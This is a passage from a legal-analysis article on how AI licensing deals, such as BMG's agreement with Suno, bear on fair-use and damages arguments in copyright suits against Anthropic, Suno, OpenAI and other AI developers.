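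BMG would also have to define what Anthropic must stop using. Loeb & Loeb explain that Judge Lee rejected the Concord I publishers' proposal partly because it could have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, including ones the publishers hadn't yet acquired. Anthropic had no clear way to identify them all. An order limited to BMG's 493 songs would be much easier to follow, but would leave out more than 99.9% of the company's catalogue.

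If BMG proves infringement and Judge Lee refuses an injunction, she might order Anthropic to pay a continuing royalty. The Federal Circuit accepted that remedy for some patent cases in *Paice v. Toyota* (2007). The court would then be imposing a licensee BMG hadn't chosen and setting the terms, and the Suno contract would be an obvious reference for setting the rate.

### Can BMG complain about dilution while it licenses Suno?

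BMG alleges that Anthropic dilutes the market for its songs, but BMG will earn money from Suno, which produces far more songs. If each of Suno's two million paying subscribers made just one song a month, they would make 12 million in six months. That is about 100 times the nearly 120,000 requests for lyrics that the Concord I publishers say Claude received over a similar period.

Suno's songs make it harder for BMG to prove that Claude caused a loss. In the comparison Judge Chhabria proposed in *Kadrey*, those songs would be on the market whether or not Anthropic could train on BMG's lyrics. BMG would have to show how much more Claude's lyrics harm a market already crowded with millions of Suno songs.

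BMG can reply that it objects only to unauthorised AI music, and it has been consistent about this. In July 2026 it joined other music companies in proposing that official charts exclude unauthorised AI recordings. According to Music Business Worldwide, it also welcomed measures to limit the mass production of "inauthentic or low-quality content" when it announced the Suno agreement. Suno also shares its revenue, which could offset some of songwriters' losses.

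That policy makes business sense but doesn't fit the dilution theory very well. Suppose a café owner replaces a playlist of commercial songs with music made on Suno. The songwriters lose the same royalties whether or not Suno had a licence. Those who joined BMG's agreement may get some of the money back, but those who refused face more competition and get no share of the revenue. If BMG tells the court that competition from AI songs discourages songwriters, Anthropic can ask why BMG agreed to help build a song generator.

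The problem is worst for production music, the part of BMG's catalogue where dilution seems most likely. Broadcasters, advertisers and film-makers license this music for background use, and BMG's complaint lists BMG Production Music US among its trading names. Buyers often care more about mood and price than about who wrote the music, so AI music could easily replace it. But much of it has no words, and BMG accuses Anthropic of training Claude on lyrics, so Suno is a more obvious threat to these instrumental tracks than Claude is.

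The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supports Anthropic in Concord I, rejects dilution as a copyright harm. EFF compares language models to the video recorder in the *Betamax* case. The film studios lost that case, and a video-rental business that few people had expected grew up afterwards. Anthropic could present Suno's payments to BMG as a similar unexpected benefit. The comparison is flawed because the studios profited from rentals by selling tapes, whereas Suno pays BMG for permission. If AI companies could train on everything for free, they would have less reason to share their revenue.

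EFF also warns that if training requires licences, only a few wealthy companies will be able to afford it, and a few large copyright owners will be able to veto it. BMG's deal with Suno does not ease that concern, because Suno had raised more than $400 million in June 2026, two months before it signed, and a small start-up might not be able to get a similar deal.

### What would the price of the deal show?

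If BMG wins and asks for its actual losses, the Suno contract might serve as a benchmark for the fee Anthropic should have paid. In *Oracle v. SAP* (2014), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that a jury's $1.3 billion award to Oracle was too speculative. The jury had based the award on a hypothetical licence for software that an SAP subsidiary had copied. The court said copyright owners don't have to produce comparable licences, but may find it hard to prove an amount without them.

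The terms of BMG's deal with Suno are secret, but if BMG received 1% of Suno's $300 million in annual revenue, all of it for compositions, it would get $3 million a year. Spread evenly over four million songs, that would be 75 cents per song each year, or about $370 for the 493 songs in the lawsuit.

BMG would prefer to apply the percentage to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $14 billion in February 2026. One per cent of that is $140 million a year for the catalogue. That works out to $35 a year per song, or about $17,000 a year for the 493 songs. Anthropic would answer that the same percentage makes no sense for Claude, because songs are Suno's whole business but only a tiny part of Claude's training text.

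Both figures are far below the $369,750 that BMG would get for those songs at the statutory minimum. Hits are worth more than the average song. If each song on the list were worth 100 times the average, the yearly fee would be about $37,000 by the first method and $1.7 million by the second. Because the methods differ by a factor of almost 50, the parties could still disagree widely about the fee even if the contract price were known.

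The date of the hypothetical negotiation is also a problem here. Courts normally assume the negotiation took place when the infringement began, and in early 2021 Anthropic was a new company with no product, so a fee based on its revenue would at first have been zero. In patent cases, judges sometimes consider later events when setting the hypothetical price, and BMG would want Judge Lee to do the same.

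BMG can avoid most of these problems by choosing statutory damages at any time before final judgment. But if Suno's licence is cheap, Anthropic could cite it to argue for an award near the statutory minimum. BMG alleged in March that Anthropic had "saved vast sums" by not paying licence fees, a claim that would be less convincing if Suno were paying less than a dollar a song.

BMG may not be able to keep the Suno deal's financial terms from Anthropic. If BMG cites the deal as proof of a market, Anthropic will almost certainly ask for the whole contract, including how much of the money was for past use and how much was for compositions. A judge can allow only outside lawyers and experts to see the contract, but they could still use its terms against BMG. BMG might therefore decide that the deal isn't worth citing, especially if Suno paid little for the compositions.

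## How do licensing deals affect other AI training lawsuits?

BMG's licence to Suno is only loosely comparable with what Anthropic did. Universal and Sony have a closer comparison in their suit against Suno, because Suno now pays Warner and BMG for the same kind of music that it took from Universal and Sony without paying. Other plaintiffs have comparisons that are closer than BMG's but weaker than Universal and Sony's, and some have no licences to cite.

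### Universal and Sony against Suno

The three major record companies sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024 over 560 recordings, and Warner dropped out when it licensed Suno in November 2025. In UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 25 August, the remaining labels say Suno infringed their copyrights by copying recordings to train its models. They also say it broke a separate law by getting around the technology YouTube uses to prevent downloads. The labels argue that fair use is no defence to the second accusation, so licensing evidence mainly affects the first.

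The labels used an audio-fingerprinting service to find their recordings in Suno's training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. They then tried to add about 61,000 recordings to the case. Judge F. Dennis Saylor said those belonged in a parallel case, so the labels filed a second suit in September, over 60,202 recordings. At the maximum of $150,000 per recording for wilful infringement, Suno could owe $84 million in the first case and about $9 billion in the second. Even a 5% chance of losing $9 billion is an expected loss of $450 million, roughly what Suno raised from investors in June. If Suno buys licences from Universal and Sony, it will be very hard to tell how much of the price is for the music and how much is for ending the lawsuits.

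Suno admits it trained on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some of the labels' recordings. Its first defence is fair use. Suno says any copying happened in a back-end process that the public never sees, and that it copied to make a new product, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

US law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording, provided they don't copy the recorded sounds. This may be why the labels object to Suno's training but don't claim that its songs infringe. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026), Suno says the labels' theory of harm is that Suno's tracks dilute the labels' share of streaming. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether dilution counts as harm, so the labels have good reason to argue lost licence fees as well.

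PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that summary judgment motions in the labels' first case against Suno are due by 22 June 2027. Suno wants the second case to wait for the fair-use ruling in the first. Judge Lee will probably rule in Concord I long before then.

### Has Suno disproved its own argument?

Suno has argued throughout the case that there is no workable market in recordings for AI training. *Plaintiffs' Objection to the Magistrate Judge's April 6, 2026 Discovery Ruling* (2026), by UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment, quotes Suno's reasons. Suno suggested that a record company might not be able to supply enough data, and that an AI company might not be able to get the rights to the compositions as well as the recordings. It also said the labels' own AI deals were for products that "look nothing like Suno".

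Suno's recent deals address most of these problems. Axios reports that Suno trained v6 on user data and Warner's music, so it evidently found enough licensed recordings to launch a product. The BMG agreement covers both recordings and compositions, which helps with the second problem, though co-written songs may still need permission from other publishers. Suno would also struggle to argue that its own licences are for a different kind of product. Its best reply is that the original lawsuit concerns its earlier models, not v6. It built those without the labels' permission and let people download songs more freely, and perhaps nobody would have sold it a licence for that.

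Universal and Sony claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). This claim is slightly awkward for the labels, because if v6 still depends on their recordings, it is weaker evidence that a developer can manage with licensed music alone.

The labels' complaint also quotes an early investor in Suno, who told *Rolling Stone* in 2024 that if the company had started out with record deals, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it." The investor thought Suno needed to build its product without those constraints. One investor's opinion doesn't prove much about Suno's motives. It suggests that Suno's backers found licences unattractive, but that doesn't mean Suno couldn't have obtained them.

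Whether the lost fees count is still undecided. Judge Saylor isn't bound by *Tresóna*, the Ninth Circuit's decision about the choir, but he still has to decide how transformative the training was. Suno relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The labels answer that Suno had no reason to copy their music except to produce competing music, which would make the case much more like *Ross*. A judge could reasonably find the training somewhat transformative, since Suno's songs are new but serve the same listeners as the old ones, and licences can make the most difference in that situation.

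### Who gets to see Warner's contract?

Universal and Sony have so far failed to obtain Suno's agreement with Warner. In *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes*, Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson (2026) refused to make Suno hand it over, because he considered its relevance "marginal" and worried that disclosure would discourage other settlements. In his view, lawsuit settlements provide little evidence about markets for intellectual property.

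The labels objected that Warner and Suno did more than end their lawsuit, since Suno also took a licence to train future models. They added that Rule 408, which restricts the use of settlements as evidence at trial, doesn't stop one side from obtaining them before trial. If Suno can keep the contract secret, the labels want Judge Saylor to stop it from arguing that no market for training licences exists.

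Suno replied that fear of losing in court influences the terms of such deals, and that the contract would give the labels a "blueprint" of what Suno was willing to accept, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. That concern is fair because Warner had sued over the same conduct. The labels may also have commercial reasons for asking to see the contract. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony must be allowed to see Warner's deal with Suno* points out that they might learn why Warner accepted a partner that won't agree to the restrictions Universal wants.

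Levenson's reasoning is more convincing about the price than about whether a market exists. Suno and Warner have announced that Suno will train on Warner's music with permission, and that remains true whatever Suno paid. The labels' fallback request therefore seems reasonable. No ruling on their objection had been reported by early December.

The filings reported so far concern Warner's deal, and neither side appears to have relied on BMG's. Suno could find BMG's deal harder to dismiss because BMG wasn't suing it, so Levenson's point about settlements of lawsuits applies less directly. However, the BMG deal also dealt with past use.

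BMG is unlikely to get the same secrecy in its own case. Universal and Sony agreed to give Suno all their signed licences for AI training, along with their messages to the companies they negotiated with. Their objection cites two rulings from the district where BMG is suing. In *Onan v. Databricks*, the court ordered disclosure of training licences partly because they might show that a developer could have assembled its data without infringing. Anthropic could cite that ruling to ask for BMG's contract with Suno.

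### Can licensing rebut a charge of misuse?

Suno also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, a defence that some courts allow when an owner uses copyright to claim more control than the law gives it. Suno alleges that the major labels agreed among themselves not to deal with AI companies. Warner's licence with Suno makes that allegation harder to believe.

Levenson was unimpressed by the theory even before BMG and Suno signed their deal. He noted that the federal appeals court for Massachusetts has never adopted the defence, and that Universal and Sony had produced several licences with AI developers. He wrote that those licences went "a long way toward extinguishing" any idea of a blockade.

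Suno still wants Apple to testify about its current licensing talks with Universal and Sony, and whether Apple has considered running Apple Music without one of their catalogues. According to PayAuthors, Suno says the labels use their catalogues to make streaming services accept anti-AI terms. A federal court in California scheduled a hearing on Apple's objection for 1 December, and no outcome had been reported a few days later.

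Suno argues both that licensing can't work and that the labels wrongly refuse to license, and both could be true even though they seem to conflict. If three companies control most popular recordings and none will license them, there is no workable market, and it would be unfair for those companies to complain of harm to a market they had blocked. The deals with Klay, Udio and Suno make this hard to argue about 2026, but they are weaker evidence about 2023, when Suno launched.

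In New York, Sony is still suing Udio over 333 recordings, although Universal and Warner have settled with Udio and granted it licences. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* describes Sony as betting that a court will set the standard for the industry. Sony can cite its rivals' licences as evidence of a market, but both deals ended lawsuits, so Sony faces the same difficulty as with Warner's deal.

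### What do Sony and Warner Chappell say about AI licences?

On 28 August 2026, Sony's and Warner's publishing companies sued Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann over training, torrenting and lyrics that Claude produced. The companies make accusations much like BMG's but say considerably more about licensing than BMG did in March.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell (2026), in their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, allege that they work with "multiple AI companies" and have agreements covering the use of their compositions "on platforms with which Anthropic competes". BMG's original complaint contained no similar allegation. If one of those platforms is a general-purpose chatbot whose developer paid to train on lyrics, the publishers have the evidence that every other music plaintiff has lacked.

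The publishers word this carefully, though, without naming the platforms or saying that the licences cover training. A chatbot developer might have paid only to display lyrics when users ask for them, as lyric sites do. The publishers might even mean music generators, since people can ask either Claude or Suno for a song lyric. They will have to produce the agreements if they want to rely on them, and what Anthropic's lawyers find there could change the case considerably.

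The publishers say that Anthropic's copying deprives them of licence fees and undermines "potential and existing licensing markets" for lyrics. They also argue that lyrics are not free to copy just because anyone can read them online, since lyric sites pay to display them, but the licences those sites buy do not cover training.

They have a better answer than BMG to the objection that the licences came too late. Like Round Hill, they treat each new Claude model as a new act of copying, and their list of models runs to July 2026. Warner licensed Suno in November 2025, and both companies licensed Klay that month, so some of the alleged copying happened after those deals.

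### News, books and pictures

To predict how useful an industry's licences will be in court, it helps to know how many cover something close to the disputed use and whether the plaintiff itself sold any.

News publishers can point to licences that match their claims more closely than BMG's do. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after months of licensing talks failed. OpenAI, the defendant itself, has since bought licences for journalism from many of the newspaper's competitors. One is News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* reported that News Corp's deal, signed in May 2024, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The Times also made its own deal in May 2025 with Amazon, which may use its articles to train models and show excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant. The *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay $20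 million to $25 million a year.

OpenAI can still argue that it was paying for current articles and display rights, not for permission to train on old articles. Its January 2024 blog post, *OpenAI and journalism*, called training fair use while promoting its partnerships with news organisations. The post also said no single source, including the Times, was significant to what its models learned. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said something similar about lyrics.

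Amazon's payment has the same timing problem as Suno's, because the Times signed the deal 17 months after it sued OpenAI. Judge Stein has to follow both *TVEyes*, where the court counted lost licensing income against fair use, and *Bill Graham*, where it didn't. The Times wants him to treat its case like *TVEyes*.

Book publishers have fewer comparable deals, but one has a known price. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered authors of selected non-fiction books $2,500 each, half of a $5,000 fee, to let an AI company train on a book for three years. Authors could refuse. That price is better evidence of a licence's value than the $3,100 per book that Anthropic paid to settle *Bartz*, because the AI company was paying for future training, not to end a lawsuit. But it comes from only one publisher's offer for selected non-fiction, and the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* relied mainly on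 the licensing market in general.

Picture agencies have the best answer to the timing objection. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, licensed images to OpenAI in 2021, and OpenAI's chief executive later called those images critical to training its image generator DALL-E. Its competitor Getty Images announced its first legal action against Stability AI in January 2023, saying it had already licensed technology companies to train AI systems, and sued Stability in the United States the next month. A developer choosing training images in 2022 could therefore have known that others were paying for such images, whereas a developer collecting lyrics in 2021 probably couldn't have known of similar deals for lyrics.

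| Plaintiff and defendant | Closest licences | Has the plaintiff sold any AI licences? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno | Warner's and BMG's, with Suno itself | Yes, to several AI developers |
| The New York Times v. OpenAI | News publishers' deals with OpenAI itself | Yes, to Amazon, after suing |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | Stock photographs for image generators | Yes, before suing |
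| Book authors v. Anthropic and Meta | A few publishers' deals, mostly for non-fiction | The authors relied mainly on the general market |
| Sony and Warner Chappell v. Anthropic | Unnamed platforms that compete with Anthropic | Yes, but the terms are unclear |
| BMG v. Anthropic | Compositions for music generators | Yes, to Suno, after suing |

The table doesn't predict who will win. The last two columns would be irrelevant under Judge Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*. BMG's position is among the weakest in the table because the known buyer of its licences makes a different product, not because BMG has sold too few of them.

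### What if nobody sells licences in your field?

Suppose a newspaper reporter and an unpaid blogger write equally original accounts of the same election, and a developer copies both. The newspaper can show the court a dozen licensing deals, but the blogger has none to show. Nobody has ever offered to pay to train on bloggers' posts, and buying permission from millions of bloggers individually would cost more than most posts are worth.

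Under the Copyright Office's approach, the fourth factor could therefore favour the newspaper but not the blogger. This makes some economic sense, since the blogger hasn't lost a fee that anyone would have paid. But it means protection depends partly on how well an industry has organised its sales. Photographers who work through an agency have better evidence than illustrators who sell their own commissions, even if image generators do more damage to the illustrators.

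An illustrator might do better by arguing dilution, which wouldn't require a market in training licences. She could try to show that clients now generate the pictures they used to commission. *Ross* helps her only a little. Thomson Reuters won without having sold any AI licences, but it had AI products of its own, which most illustrators don't.

Class actions can also help people who could never negotiate alone. The *Bartz* settlement paid for books whether or not anyone had ever asked to license them. In August, Judge Saylor refused to dismiss independent musicians' proposed class action against Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*. But US law generally allows statutory damages only for works the owner registered in time, which publishers and record companies do routinely and bloggers hardly ever do.

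Licensing money may not reach everyone who did the work, even in fields with plenty of licences. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner, claiming that they licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* reports that Warner has asked the court to dismiss the suit. The union's claim depends on its contract with the labels, not on fair use. But the dispute is a reason to be careful with the argument that licensing protects creators, because a court can count a lost fee as harm to the copyright owner even if the performers would have received none of it.

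### Do big deals favour big companies?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation has warned that only wealthy companies could afford licences. This applies most strongly to a three-person start-up, or to a university group that gives its models away and has no revenue to share. If judges treat the big companies' deals as proof that developers must pay, small developers could lose a fair-use defence and still have no realistic way to buy a licence. The big companies might not mind, since a fee they can easily afford would keep competitors out. They may also have trained successful models on unlicensed work before anyone made them pay, a chance newcomers wouldn't get.

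A court could partly avoid this by asking whether a licence was available to developers like the defendant. Texaco could easily have bought one from the Copyright Clearance Center. A student with a laptop can't buy one through a secret contract between a major label and a company worth $5.4 billion. But a rule that lets small companies copy works that large companies must license would be hard to maintain, because small AI companies can become large very quickly.

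Collective licensing is a more practical answer. An organisation sells one licence for the work of many owners, usually at a standard rate, and divides the money among them. American cafés, for example, buy blanket licences from organisations such as ASCAP and BMI instead of negotiating with every songwriter whose music they play. The Swedish society STIM began offering a collective licence for AI training in September 2025.

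Suppose such a society charged AI music companies 10% of their revenue. A start-up with revenue of $200,000 would pay $20,000, and a company with revenue of $300 million would pay $30 million. Both would get the same catalogue without hiring a team of negotiators. If 100,000 songwriters shared the $30 million equally, each would get $300, including those no AI company would have approached. The society could charge researchers little or nothing.

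This would work less well for a general-purpose model, which learns from songs, books, news, photographs and computer code. If ten societies each wanted 10% of revenue, nothing would be left for the developer. The societies would have to agree on how much each kind of work contributes, which Anthropic and the music publishers can't settle even for lyrics. Joint pricing also raises competition concerns. ASCAP and BMI have operated under antitrust settlements with the US government since 1941, and a federal judge can set their rates if they can't agree with a customer.

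Collective licensing would make permission cheaper for small developers, but it would also weaken their argument that they don't need permission, because a published price list is the kind of easy way to pay that counted against Texaco. The trade may be worthwhile for a start-up that wants certainty, but not for a developer that was already entitled to train for free. Songwriters who don't want their work used for training at any price would need a way to opt out, which would leave gaps in the catalogue.

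### Why do licences matter less in Germany?

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA over song lyrics, without weighing the American fair-use factors. The court held that a model copies lyrics when it memorises them, and that the German exception for text and data mining doesn't cover this, according to The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics*, which notes that the judgment isn't final. Under that approach, GEMA can show infringement without proving that AI companies buy lyrics. Licences matter more for damages, which German courts can set at the fee a reasonable buyer and seller would have agreed. In GEMA's later case against Suno, the same court did consider fair use, because some of the training took place in the United States. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* explains that the court applied all four factors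 to that training and found that each favoured the composers. The court distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, partly because Suno had produced songs substantially similar to the originals. American judges don't have to follow the decision, but Universal and Sony will surely want Judge Saylor to consider it.
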